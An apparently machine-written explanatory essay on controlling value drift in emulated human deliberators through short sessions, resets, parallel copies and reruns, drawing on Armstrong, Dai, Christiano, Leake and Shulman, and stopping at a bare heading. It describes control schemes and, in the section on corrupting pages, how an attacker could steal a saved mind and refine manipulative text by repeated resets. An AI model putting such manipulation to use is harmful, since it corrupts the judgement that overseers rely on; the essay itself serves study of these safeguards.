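# Resetting, copying and rerunning emulated human deliberators to control drift in their values

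## Emulated deliberators, drift and the four controls

A whole-brain emulation (an emulation, for short) is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Writers on the long-term future have proposed that emulated people think, at high speed, about what humanity should want in the long run, and that humanity act on their conclusion or at least give it weight. An emulation doing this work is called a deliberator. A mind that thinks for centuries may change for bad reasons, and its conclusion may depend on accidents such as which argument it encountered first. Most of the proposed remedies rely on returning the deliberator to its exact state before the thinking began, which is impossible for a living person.

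### From a brain to a saved state

An emulation copies a mechanism, while a cruder model copies only its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. This difference matters a good deal for deliberation because the questions will be new, and an answer is worth having only if it is produced in the way the person's own answer would have been.

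In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) say the most foreseeable way to make an emulation starts with high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue. Software then reconstructs the neurons and their connections, and modellers add the details of cell behaviour that the images don't show. The result is a very long list of numbers that describes the state of the brain, and rules for how those numbers change. A digital computer applies the rules in small steps of simulated time, and the state is well defined between steps.

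Operators can therefore store the whole list at one moment as a saved state. If they load it on a second machine, they have a copy. If they load it again a year later, the emulation carries on with no sense that a year has passed. If the computer works through the steps faster than a living brain would, the emulation experiences more time (subjective time) than passes outside. Fitting five subjective years of research into one week, for instance, would require running the emulation about 260 times faster than a person.

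Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress towards emulation only in small organisms such as worms and flies, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded" even the flies. Claims about emulated people therefore deserve different degrees of trust. If a digital emulation of a person ever exists, operators could almost certainly save, copy and restart it, as they can other digital programs. It is less certain that it would run fast, because simulating a mammal's brain in real time already strains memory and the links between processors. Nobody knows how a human mind would hold up over a thousand subjective years.

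### Ten thousand years or a week

The idea is attractive because some decisions deserve far more thought than anyone has time to give them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how values might persist into the far future, points out that writing preserves little of what a person thinks, whereas a stored emulation would preserve the entire mind. Later generations could ask it about choices its original never foresaw. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* briefly mentions that emulations might also supply a "ground truth" for human values or take part in a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out its aims before doing anything irreversible.

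Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argued for caution in a short post of 11 February 2019, *Would I think for ten thousand years?* He contrasted two ways of delegating to copies of himself. In the first, a copy ponders morality for ten thousand years and the world then does whatever the copy would have done. He thought this invites changes in the copy's values. In the second, ten copies think about ten set theorems for a subjective week each and return a proof or a counterexample, which seemed to him much safer. For cases in between, he suggested considering the length of thought, the nature of the problem and how much information the copies return.

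The theorem copies are safer for two separate reasons. They have far less time in which to change, since ten thousand years is more than half a million weeks. An outsider can also check a proof line by line, whatever has happened to the mind that found it, but nobody can check a moral conclusion that way. Cutting the ten thousand years into weeks would therefore give the moral question only part of the safety that the theorems have.

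Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about the philosophy of AI, asked why anyone had to solve the problem in advance, since the copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself against drift after that. Armstrong answered that he had already found faults in such schemes that other people had not expected, so an attempt led by one of those people would have failed. He barely trusted himself to do better, and expected to fail if he had to guard his values using only what he found inside the simulation. Dai's suggestion does seem to depend on luck, because the copy has to finish its work on drift before drift spoils that work.

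Dai thought the social setting was the more urgent problem, since a person who thinks alone for even a few years would probably go mad. When another commenter proposed leaving this question to the emulations too, he replied that someone must still choose the initial arrangements: who joins the group, how members deal with one another, how the group gives a single answer when its members disagree, and when the rules may change. A bad choice could damage the group before it fixed its own rules. One participant pictured a research team of at least thirty people, ideally a few hundred including friends and family, living in a virtual copy of a pleasant town. Armstrong agreed that social dynamics might help against drift, but he compared most such plans to locking researchers in a house without internet for ten years. He thought everyone would see the flaws at once if nobody had used the word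 "simulation". Dai was less troubled because he expected the real world to soon become alien and unsettling too, and a designed environment might compare well with it.

Another commenter asked what the alternative was, since anyone who rejects the judgement of a self that has thought for many years must rely on a self that has thought for fewer, which could also be wrong. This is a fair objection to any control that works by cutting thought short. The same commenter proposed running several copies with slightly randomised starting conditions. Living people could instead do the ten thousand years of thinking themselves, over many generations, but they would have to avert every catastrophe in the meantime, and values also shift between generations.

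### When has a changed mind drifted?

Suppose that operators scan a judge and store the resulting emulation on day zero. They then ask it whether humanity should soon permit irreversible settlement of other star systems. The question suits long deliberation because a mistake would be hard to undo. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a closely related example of lock-in, an event after which far fewer futures remain likely. In that example, many independent groups send out waves of settlers in different directions, and coordination among them becomes permanently impossible.

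On day zero the judge leans towards yes on settlement, but after a subjective month it says no. Different histories could lead to this same answer. The judge may have worked through the problem of coordinating settlers across interstellar distances and realized for the first time that no later government could call them back. It may have become lonely and gloomy, and stopped caring whether future people would exist. Or the operators may have presented the case against settlement first, and the judge never quite shook off that first impression.

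The first history is learning, in which the judge changes its view for reasons its starting self would accept if shown them. The second is drift, a change in a deliberator's values or standards of judgement that its starting self, properly informed, would not endorse. The third is contingency, the dependence of a conclusion on features that should not matter, such as the order in which arguments arrived. Contingency does not require a change in values, since a judge with fixed standards could still give one answer if it heard the objections first and another if it heard them last. A judge can also drift without changing its verdict. It might keep saying yes while its reasons change from concern for future people to a taste for conquest.

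Other writers use "value drift" more loosely. The LessWrong entry *Value Drift*, which lists Armstrong's post, uses the term for changes over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often changes that nobody intended. Marisa Jurczyk, who asked *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* in 2019, had seen the term used broadly for any change in values and narrowly for the loss of altruistic motivation. In the broad sense, growing wiser counts as drift. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *Value drift*, accepts this and says that drift can be desirable, but notes that some people would recoil on learning that their future self had moved to the other end of the political spectrum. That reaction does not show that the future self is wrong, because the present self may be reacting to something it does not yet understand.

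The stricter definition therefore depends heavily on the phrase "properly informed", which is hard to make precise. If the operators can explain the judge's new reason to a day-zero copy in an hour, they can do so and see whether the copy comes to agree. But if the reason takes twenty years to grasp, informing the copy means putting it through twenty years of thought, and by the time it approves, it may have drifted too. The test works best for short arguments, where drift was least likely to begin with.

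### How values change

Most of the ordinary causes of change in human values would also affect an emulated person. One is bodily state. People judge differently when they are tired, ill or frightened, and so would an emulation, because the brain it copies responds to hormones and other signals from the body. The simulated environment would have to supply those signals, so the operators would control them. Armstrong was unsure how he would react to knowing that his emotions and tiredness could be manipulated.

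Age might harden values rather than make them drift. One reader of Armstrong's post feared this more than drift, worrying that values form in youth and then set into a rigid system that no longer responds to the world. Some of that hardening comes from ageing tissue, which an emulation might not have, but some seems to come from decades of repeating the same thoughts, and faster hardware would fit those decades into less calendar time. Social pressure from companions may also shift a deliberator's values towards theirs, though a deliberator without companions faces the isolation that worried Dai.

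Drift caused by new arguments is hard to control because deliberators need new arguments to learn. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that people seem to store their values as a scattered mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, rather than in a separate part of the mind that learning would leave unchanged, so new experience may occasionally shift them. Freezing the emulated brain would prevent these shifts, but it would also prevent learning. The program would also no longer be a good emulation, because the minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set includes connections that grow and disappear as they do in a living brain.

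### Short sessions, resets, parallel copies and reruns

The four controls let the emulated brain change but limit the effects of those changes. A session is one continuous run of a deliberator from a saved state. A short session, say one subjective week for the judge, gives its values less time to drift. But short sessions achieve little by themselves, because if the operators pause the judge every Friday and resume it on Monday from where it stopped, the weeks still add up to centuries.

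A reset prevents drift from accumulating. The operators end the session and start again from the day-zero state, which undoes every change the session made to the mind. Anything outside the mind survives, including a handover note (the written record that one session leaves for the next) and the briefing (the material that a fresh copy receives before it judges).

Parallel copies are emulations that start from the same saved state and run at the same time, while a rerun is a further session on the same question from that state. If the copies never communicate, running them together or in turn makes no difference to their conclusions. However, parallel copies can argue with one another, and operators can design a rerun after seeing what earlier sessions concluded. In both cases, operators compare the conclusions of the resulting set of copies or reruns, which is called an ensemble.

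Memory erasure is considerably weaker than a reset because it removes recollections but leaves other changes in place. If the judge spent its week with a persuasive companion, erasure might remove every memory of their conversations but leave the judge's sympathy for the companion's cause, much as people with amnesia can keep a feeling after forgetting the event that produced it. Erasure is also harder, because the operator must find the memory among the connections of the brain and know which other changes came with it. A reset requires a good copy of the file but no understanding of the brain.

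Reruns have a complication of their own, which comes from the way digital programs work. Write s(t) for the state of the emulation after step t, u(t) for what its surroundings feed into it, and r(t) for any random numbers the program uses. The next state is then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), r(t)),

where f stands for the fixed rules. If s(0), all the inputs and all the random numbers are the same as before, then so is every later state, down to the wording of the verdict. Random numbers in ordinary software usually come from a formula with a stored starting value, so restoring that value repeats them too. A thousand exact reruns of the judge would produce a thousand identical answers and tell the operators nothing that the first had not. Their agreement would be a fact about computers.

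Each run must therefore differ in the order of the arguments, the briefing, the companions, the random numbers or the saved state itself. Linssen and Koene mention electrical noise and differences between components in analog hardware, which would probably make two runs diverge even if operators changed nothing. But such variation is a poor substitute for changes that operators choose, because it may not affect the features they worry about. For example, a judge who always hears the case for settlement first may say yes however much electrical noise there is.

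Varying the conditions also cannot correct a shared bias, an error that all the copies have because they share a saved state or a work setting. If the judge was in a reckless mood on the day of the scan, every copy starts out reckless. The scan may add errors of its own. Linssen and Koene warn that connections missed during reconstruction could erase or distort memories, and each reset would restore that damage.

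## Short sessions and fresh copies: the designs and what gets past a reset

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), a paper about labour and political power, describes a way to keep emulated workers' values fixed by resetting them. Shulman asked how such workers would behave in a competitive economy. He did not consider asking them what humanity should want, but his method would apply to a deliberator with little change. Paul Christiano and Tamsin Leake, two researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), later produced designs closer to deliberation. The designs differ mainly in how long one mind may think and what it passes on.

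### Copying a mind from its best hour

In Shulman's procedure, the operators save the emulation regularly and find the saved state in which it worked best. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so the best state may be far more productive than the average one. For each short task, the operators start a copy from the best state, let it do the task, delete it, and give its computing power to a fresh copy for the next task. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so. If a job needs knowledge that the best state lacks, a copy first learns the material, the operators save it, and copies of the new state do the job in short pieces.

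The same procedure can hold values steady. Copies from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, and the operators can study these at length by giving the copies psychological tests, staging situations for them and watching the software as it runs. A copy that passes might still change later, as it gains experiences of its own. Shulman therefore has the copies consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values can diverge. He calls a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves in this way a superorganism. (Whether anyone may ask this of them is a separate moral question.)

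Sessions last about an hour when the aim is productivity, and an unspecified "limited time" when the aim is stable values. The reset restores the whole mind. Finished work carries over to the next session, and so does learning whenever the operators save a copy that has learned something.

Shulman imagined superorganisms staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with fresh copies replacing the members after they had worked briefly, so that their ideology could not drift. He noted that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. A reset keeps whatever values the saved state has. This matters more for a deliberator than for a police officer, because somebody else has already written down what the officer should do. The operators can test whether the settlement judge is honest and cares about future people, but it is much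 harder to see how they would test its judgement on a question they cannot answer themselves.

One of his examples also limits what the copies may tell one another. Two states that distrust each other might enforce a treaty through joint teams of emulated inspectors. Regular resets would make each state less afraid that the inspectors could use what they learned to attack it. The inspectors' messages would be public, and short enough to leave little room for codes. Short messages would work poorly for a deliberator, which may need many pages to explain an argument, whereas inspectors mostly need to report whether they found a violation.

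### One mind with no time limit

Christiano's first design, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), goes almost to the opposite extreme. It was meant to give a powerful AI system a precise goal without stating what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this general approach indirect normativity. People specify a process for finding the right values and rely on it to find them.

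The definition has two main parts: a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, and an imaginary computer of unlimited power for the modelled person to use. A computer search would find the brain model by looking for one that fits brain-imaging data. The modelled person thinks for as long as necessary and then outputs a number, which the AI system tries to make as high as possible. The system only has to reason about what the process would probably output, not run all of it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the goal to the number of primes below some astronomically large figure, which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

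In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong post announcing the essay, Christiano gave a practical reason for the design. Because catastrophe threatened, he argued, people should spend their effort on avoiding death and delegate what philosophy they could to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". The design specified the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

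The design has one session with no fixed end. Christiano was willing to have the imaginary computer stop any program that ran for, say, a million years, in case the person accidentally started an endless loop. But he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long programs eventually, which rules out a general cut-off. The person returns to an earlier state only if they arrange it, and they need no handover notes because they remember what came before.

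Most readers' comments under *formalizing value extrapolation* were about the AI system, such as whether it could reason about such a goal or would use up the universe trying, but a few were about what happens to the modelled person. One reader imagined a prisoner who must spend the rest of his life on a single moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or so resentful that he gives the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by making a very pleasant environment and a community to work with, perhaps out of copies of himself or emulations of other people. The same reader then pointed out that early choices about the environment could affect all the later ones, so the result might be chaotic. The person might also create an attractive companion and put off the work indefinitely.

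Another commenter objected that the first person has to organize a society that resists drift and avoid drifting himself while he does so. The commenter thought this far too hard for one person. Dai's later suggestion to Armstrong has the same weakness.

Christiano accepted that values might change in this setting. He gave the example of a person who realizes he is living in a hypothetical situation and then revises his view of how much people in such situations matter. Some years later, he considered it a minor concern that the 2012 definition relies on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike real ones. He was more concerned that an AI system might be unable to reason about such an abstract goal at all.

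*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the design replaces a question about right and wrong with a question about how long to run a simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about how long a simulation should run. The post concedes that the modelled person's moral views might settle down in the long run, which would make the exact length matter little, but says this would probably depend on the other choices in the set-up. The same objection applies to short sessions, perhaps more strongly, because operators who give a copy one hour rule out any answer that rests on something a person needs two hours to appreciate.

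The prisoner example also shows how short sessions could distract the person deliberating. If the simulation stops as soon as he has an answer, he may think about his impending death instead of the question. Shulman expects the emulations who do this work to be people who can accept deletion, for instance because they regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening. That may well solve the distraction problem, but then everyone who deliberates holds an unusual view about personal survival, which could easily influence what they think humanity should want.

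### Dividing a question among copies

In later work Christiano described HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a scheme in which no copy thinks for long. A person has a fixed time, such as an hour, to answer a question. During that time he may send questions to copies of himself. Each copy has the same amount of time and may consult further copies. Christiano meant the scheme as an ideal that AI systems might approximate, so nobody would have to run all of it.

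Every copy in HCH starts from the same state and remembers nothing of what the others have done. Questions go down the tree of copies, answers come back up, and nothing else passes between them. The amount of thinking can still be very large. If each copy asks k questions, and the consultation goes d levels below the first copy, the number of sessions is

1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ = (kᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (k − 1).

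With ten questions per session and five levels, this comes to 111,111 sessions. At an hour each, they add up to more than twelve years of nonstop thinking, yet no copy ages by more than an hour if answers come back without any wait.

Suppose the operators put the settlement question to their judge in this way. The first copy spends a few minutes dividing it up. It asks one copy whether a later government could call the settlers back, another what humanity would lose by waiting a thousand years, and a third who would have the authority to decide. The copy with the recall question asks how fast the ships could travel and whether settlers would have any reason to obey orders from home. It learns that a fleet that leaves later at the same speed never catches up, and that the settlers would obey only out of goodwill. It writes a page that concludes recall is impossible in practice. The first copy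 reads this page and the other two, weighs them for half an hour, and advises against settlement for now.

No copy in this example had time to become lonely or gloomy, so the operators have removed one way the judge could have reached "no" for a bad reason. They have also changed the basis for the verdict. A judge who thought about settlement for a month would have worked through the recall problem itself. The first copy has read one page about it, and if the page on waiting contains a subtle mistake, the copy has only a few minutes to notice it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have both objected that short sessions lose understanding that only builds up over time.

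### Chaining one person's weeks

Leake's scheme is called "question-answer counterfactual intervals", or QACI. It begins with a real event in which a person sits down at a computer, receives a file that contains a question, works on it for a fixed interval (say a week), and saves a file that contains an answer. An AI system then has to work out what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. Each imagined week is a session. Its answer can include a question for another session, in which the same person is back at the start of the interval and opens the new file, so a long series of sessions can deal with a problem that is too big for any single week.

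This scheme restores a past moment, including the person's body, room and companions as well as the brain. Because the person lives through an ordinary week, nobody has to design a simulated world that keeps a human being sane. However, the scheme depends on an AI system that can model that week accurately enough to predict a thoughtful answer, which is itself a demanding requirement.

Only the files pass between sessions. They can be very long, so the practical limit is the reader's time. The person in the last of a hundred thousand week-long sessions has one week to read what the earlier sessions left and add to it. He doesn't remember writing any of it. He can spend the week checking the reasoning, which leaves little time to extend it, or he can trust the files because he recognizes his own way of thinking, although a mistaken version of himself would write the same way.

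### Can a page of text corrupt a reader within an hour?

Nobody has tried any of these designs on an emulated person. Even so, it is fairly clear what a reset restores, but not how a human reader would respond to material from other sessions. Dai once debated this with another commenter in an online discussion of Christiano's schemes.

The other commenter thought that critics had given up too early on positive arguments for safety. The critics assumed that defenders of such a system would only ever be able to say that they had run out of ideas for breaking it. The commenter wanted to show what a better argument could look like, for a system in which copies of one person read and write single pages, each for an hour. Call a page corrupting if an hour with it would damage the reader's values. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

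1. Almost none of the pages that the rest of the world would actually send into the system are corrupting.
2. A reader who starts with sound values and sees only non-corrupting pages for an hour still has sound values at the end, and so writes a non-corrupting page.
3. The next reader therefore sees only non-corrupting pages too, and the same holds for every later reader, up to the one who writes the final answer.

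This argument has the form of a mathematical induction. The claim about outside pages is the base case, and the claim about what a sound reader writes is the inductive step, which extends the result from each page to the next. The argument depends on resets, which supply a sound reader at every step so that only a page can introduce a problem. It requires only that unsafe pages almost never arrive, so the system doesn't have to recognize which pages are safe. That "almost" matters more as the system grows, because a failure that is very rare on any one page may be likely to occur somewhere among a hundred thousand.

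The commenter acknowledged from the start that the argument would be in trouble if other powerful reasoners existed, because they could write a page that corrupts a reader. Without such reasoners, the commenter guessed that the possible inputs would be safe, but wanted a much better answer than a guess before anyone ran such a system. Dai pointed out that Christiano usually assumes competition with other AI systems of comparable resources, which is the case the commenter had excluded. Dai granted that an argument of this kind might work without such competition, but he expected it to be much trickier than the sketch suggested and gave three reasons.

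He doubted that it takes a powerful reasoner to write a corrupting page. A model of the reader and fairly crude trial and error would probably be enough. The operators would then need a larger technical lead over everyone else than the commenter had in mind, and it is hard to know how large. Saved states make this problem worse, because anyone who steals the judge's file can show a page to a copy, see what happens, reset it and try another. At 260 times the speed of a living person, one machine could test more than six thousand hour-long readings a day. The operators' judge would have the same weaknesses as the stolen copy, because each reset returns it to the same saved state.

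Dai next considered honest mistakes. If the system is to match what a person could achieve in days or years of thought, the short-lived readers must pass information to one another. One of them might have a mistaken philosophical epiphany that damages its values, and then pass it on. In the settlement example, the copy that studies the cost of waiting might persuade itself that people who do not yet exist cannot lose anything, so their interests don't count. It writes up this argument with the skill that made it a good choice of judge. The operators delete that copy but its page remains, and the copy above it, which has the same mind, finds the argument convincing for the same reasons.

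This is an objection to the claim that a sound reader writes a safe page, since a person can hold good values, reason sincerely and still produce an argument that misleads the next reader. Dai accepted that if such an epiphany happens purely by chance, the operators could average it out by running the system several times with different random numbers. Rerunning would not help if the person tends towards certain wrong arguments, either by nature or because the operators have put him in such a strange environment.

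His remaining objection was about using the system more than once. The starting case covers pages that arise in the ordinary course of the world, and the system's own output is not such a page. Once people have read the first answer, it influences their later questions. The operators would have to stop any information from flowing from the first output to the second input, or show that the system, together with every part of civilization the information passes through, keeps pages safe. Otherwise someone could submit a series of innocent-looking questions and assemble a corrupting page from the answers.

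This matters even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose the judge's warning that settlers could never be recalled makes a strong impression on the operators. They still remember it when they write the next briefing, and they naturally give it a prominent place. The new copy starts from day zero with no memory of the first session, but that session has influenced the briefing it reads.

The commenter called all the objections reasonable and thought the one about repeated use was the most serious for the argument's structure. A third participant said the point about mistaken epiphanies summed up why he distrusted human reasoning in such systems, and he expected people to find stranger ways that corrupted values could be passed on. The commenter still thought people had been too quick to assume that no positive argument was possible, and asked whether Dai considered one unlikely.

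Dai replied that any such argument would probably run into similar problems, and that he saw no realistic plan for dealing with them. He thought people would need a deep understanding of metaphilosophy, of what philosophical reasoning is and when it is correct, before they could reason rigorously about a system that may encounter philosophical arguments. He didn't entirely rule out some counterintuitive approach that doesn't require this understanding. The commenter had no good response and promised to think about it.

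Dai was not optimistic about his own alternative either. He thought metaphilosophical knowledge might come as instructions that let people or emulations handle arguments safely, but natural language is imprecise and human minds have undiscovered weaknesses. It might also come as algorithms that reason about philosophy in a formal language, but these seemed very far from anything now known. Success might require insights whose form he could not foresee, or a long time without the pressure of an arms race.

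Neither side had data on how often a page of text corrupts a reader. Researchers could measure part of this by testing living people's values before and after an hour's reading. The results should apply quite well to an emulation that reacts as its original would, but they would be much less useful for predicting the effect of pages that an attacker has refined over thousands of attempts on one saved mind.

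Operators could also test each note on a spare copy before using it. The copy reads the note for an hour and then retakes psychological tests like those Shulman proposed for checking loyalty. This would probably catch a note that makes its readers callous. But it would also flag a note that contains a true and important moral argument, because that changes the reader's answers as well, so somebody would still have to judge whether the change was learning or drift.

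### Saving the mind again after it has learned

Some learning does not fit into a note. Two years of studying the physics and economics of settlement would enable a judge to do things that reading a summary would not. If the learning takes longer than a session, the operators have to do without it or save the mind again afterward. Shulman includes this second save as a way to raise productivity and separately discusses deletion as a safeguard on values. The two interfere with each other because the new save changes the state that a reset restores.

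Let S₀ be the judge on day zero and S₁ the judge after two years of study. If the operators adopt S₁ as the new saved state, every later reset undoes only what happened after S₁ and keeps the changes made between S₀ and S₁. Suppose the judge learned physics from tutors who were enthusiastic about settlement, and picked up some of their hopes. A thousand copies of S₁ will then share a bias towards yes. Each reset to S₁ restores the tutors' influence, which a reset to S₀ would have removed.

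Repeated saves can take the judge far from where it began, even if the operators compare each new state with the one before and find only a small change. If they save the judge after every two-year session, it has studied for a century by the fiftieth save. This is the same failure as pausing the judge on Friday and resuming it on Monday. The operators can guard against it by keeping the original state, S₀, and asking it what it thinks of S₅₀, which requires little more than the storage. But S₀ has not had the century of study, so it may reject S₅₀ for conclusions it would have come to share, or approve of S₅₀ because it cannot follow the argument well enough to see what is wrong.

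The choice of which state to save can introduce drift even if each copy changes only a little. Shulman suggests training thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. That is relatively safe for a skill with a clear measure of success, but for moral deliberation the operators would have to score the copies on something like the quality of their arguments. The operators would probably favour copies whose arguments appeal to them, and the next generation would inherit those copies' values too. Shulman also warns that economic competition could force emulations to adopt alterations that raise both productivity and the risk of insanity or changed values.

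The search for a peak state raises a milder version of the same worry. A worker's most productive hour can be identified from their output, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a moral judge. The judge may also be unusually sure of itself in the hour when it writes most fluently.

Operators could limit the damage by separating learning from judging. They could train one copy in physics and another in economics, save both as specialists, and leave the final decision to a copy of S₀ without this training. The tutors' enthusiasm would then not be part of the judge's saved state. It could still influence the judge through the specialists' reports, which the judge would have to read in a short session without the knowledge to check them.

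## Varied copies and reruns: what agreement would show

A judge restarted from day zero has to learn about settlement from other people's reports, and whoever writes the reports influences the verdict. The operators can measure some of this influence by starting many copies of the judge and briefing them differently. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, proposes a procedure of this kind, mostly for AI systems that protect an institution's values. The paper also mentions brain emulations, and the basic procedure needs little more than a saved state and enough hardware to run copies of it.

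### Briefing many fresh judges

When a decision is very important, or unlike any the institution has faced before, the operators start several copies of the original judge. Each copy learns only what it needs for this decision, because learning more would give its values more chances to drift. The copies receive different summaries of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies advise on what the others should hear. The copies then discuss the decision and compare their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought this could greatly reduce arbitrariness, though perhaps not eliminate it.

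They suggested a majority vote for a narrower problem, drift that is effectively random. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds each decide independently, and the institution follows the majority. If one judge in twenty becomes gloomy for reasons specific to its own session, the other nineteen outvote it. A vote does not work when a question has a huge number of possible answers. For example, hardly any two judges asked to write a constitution for a colony would write the same one. In such cases, a few judges can draft proposals while the rest vote on whether each one is safe. This should produce an acceptable plan, but not necessarily the best one.

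Suppose the settlement briefing contains four arguments: nobody could recall the settlers, delay is costly, no existing body has the authority to decide for everyone, and volunteers have a right to leave. Four arguments can go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If two advising copies each write their own version of the briefing, the operators can try every order in both versions with 48 judges. (With ten arguments there would be more than 3.6 million orders, and the operators would have to pick a sample.) Suppose also that 36 of the 48 judges say no. This result could arise in quite different ways:

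| Place of the recall argument | "No" votes if order matters | "No" votes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Second | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Third | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Last | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

The majority is three to one either way. But if order matters as much as in the middle column, operators who always put the recall argument last would probably have got a "yes" by about nine votes to three, and they couldn't discover this from the vote count alone.

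### Signs that a judge has drifted

*AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons to suspect that new information has made a judge drift. The judge's new wishes may plainly contradict a value it had clearly stated. A less-informed copy, given a limited but faithful summary, may be confident that the judge has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the verdict may depend on features of the process that the judges consider irrelevant.

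A contradiction of an earlier view is the easiest change to spot. Suppose the judge wrote on day zero that no generation should make an irreversible choice for later ones, and a copy that has studied settlement for two years now wants to launch the ships at once. The operators have good reason to look more closely, but the judge may not have realized that waiting is irreversible too. The expansion of space slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a generation that waits leaves later ones with fewer they can ever reach. The rule then forbids both choices, and the copy that seems to have abandoned it may only have noticed this problem.

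A judge can also drift without contradicting itself, because people state their goals in terms of other concepts whose meanings can shift. For example, a judge whose rule is to permit only reversible decisions might gradually come to call a decision "reversible" whenever somebody could apologize for it later. It could then permit almost any decision without changing the wording of the rule.

Asking a less-informed copy works well in the case of the judge who became lonely and stopped caring whether future people would exist. One sentence can fairly summarize that judge's reasoning, and a day-zero copy who read it would probably be sure that something had gone wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed copy object, and letting that copy question the informed one thoroughly.

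A footnote describes a weakness: a summary that omits a crucial fact can easily make a good decision sound terrible. "The judge would use force to stop ten million volunteers from leaving" may be accurate, but it sounds different once the reader learns that the ban lasts fifty years and that the volunteers voted for it. The operators therefore need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a less-informed copy that is very reluctant to declare the informed one wrong, though such a copy would probably let moderate drift through.

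Even a faithful summary can mislead if the conclusion rests on long study. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It used "distance" for how hard it is to explain such a wish to a person's present self. At a short distance, the person readily agrees once the wish is explained. At a medium distance, the wish becomes obvious only in retrospect, after extended education and argument. At a long distance, the present self finds it incomprehensible. A fresh judge is a useful check at short distances, but at medium distances it will reject some conclusions that it would have accepted after a few years of study.

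If the judges agree that order should not matter, the table's middle column is an example of votes depending on an irrelevant feature. But order may have affected how much the judges learned. If the recall argument explains how slowly people and messages travel between stars, judges who read it first may understand the other arguments better and reach a better verdict. The judges can also be wrong about what is relevant. If they all think the word "pioneer" should influence them, they will not report its effect as a fault, however much it changes their votes.

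In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers a related test that he discussed with Shulman, under which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could have talked the judges into "yes" as easily as "no", his success is little evidence about settlement. But Carlsmith notes that many ordinary values form in a similar way. For example, people become attached to whichever town or family they grow up in.

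Evolutionary debunking arguments are a particularly hard case. They hold that people have certain moral convictions because those convictions helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they are true, and that people should therefore trust those convictions less. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes such arguments as rich test cases for AI alignment because they recommend drastic revisions to human values. Suppose an informed judge decides that its wish for humanity to have many descendants has this kind of origin, and stops giving it any weight. The judge has contradicted a stated value, and a fresh copy is appalled, but the judge may be right. In Dale and Saad's view, an approach to alignment that cannot handle these arguments is not a complete solution, and the same seems true of a test for drift.

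All three signs are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for drawing conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that operators could usually identify the reason for a discrepancy. If they cannot, they can choose a suboptimal option that is certainly not catastrophic. A very cautious institution could even keep its judges away from the troublesome argument, but it would then never learn whether the argument was sound.

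### Learning how far the copies agree before learning what they say

The commenter who suggested slightly randomised copies to Armstrong also wanted them to think for different lengths of time, perhaps from one week to ten thousand years. Whoever asked the question would learn how much the copies agreed before learning what they had concluded. If agreement was high, the commenter would probably worry less about the answer.

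Withholding the answer protects against a familiar kind of cheating that people often do without noticing. An operator who hopes for settlement might call 36 "yes" votes out of 48 a consensus, but take 36 "no" votes as a sign that the experiment had gone wrong. He cannot do this if he must say how much agreement is enough before he knows which side won.

Whoever compares the deliberators' answers still has to define agreement, because two deliberators can both say no when only one of them has drifted. A score based on reasons as well as verdicts would be more informative, although whoever classifies the reasons will see the answers.

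Varying how long the judges think provides information that varying the order does not. Suppose there are six judges, the first thinks for one week, and each of the others thinks ten times as long as the one before, so that the last thinks for about 1,900 years. If the first four say yes, the longest of them after 19 years, and the last two say no, those two may have found something that takes a century to see, or they may have drifted. The operators could learn a little more by running several judges at each length, because random drift would tend to scatter the long-running judges, while a discovery would tend to bring them together. However, an isolated environment that made all of them gloomy would also tend to bring them together.

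The commenter was more worried about a copy that simply lived for ten thousand years than about one that spent that time on a single problem. If the problem was about the nature of morality, though, the commenter would probably want some change in values.

### Spread

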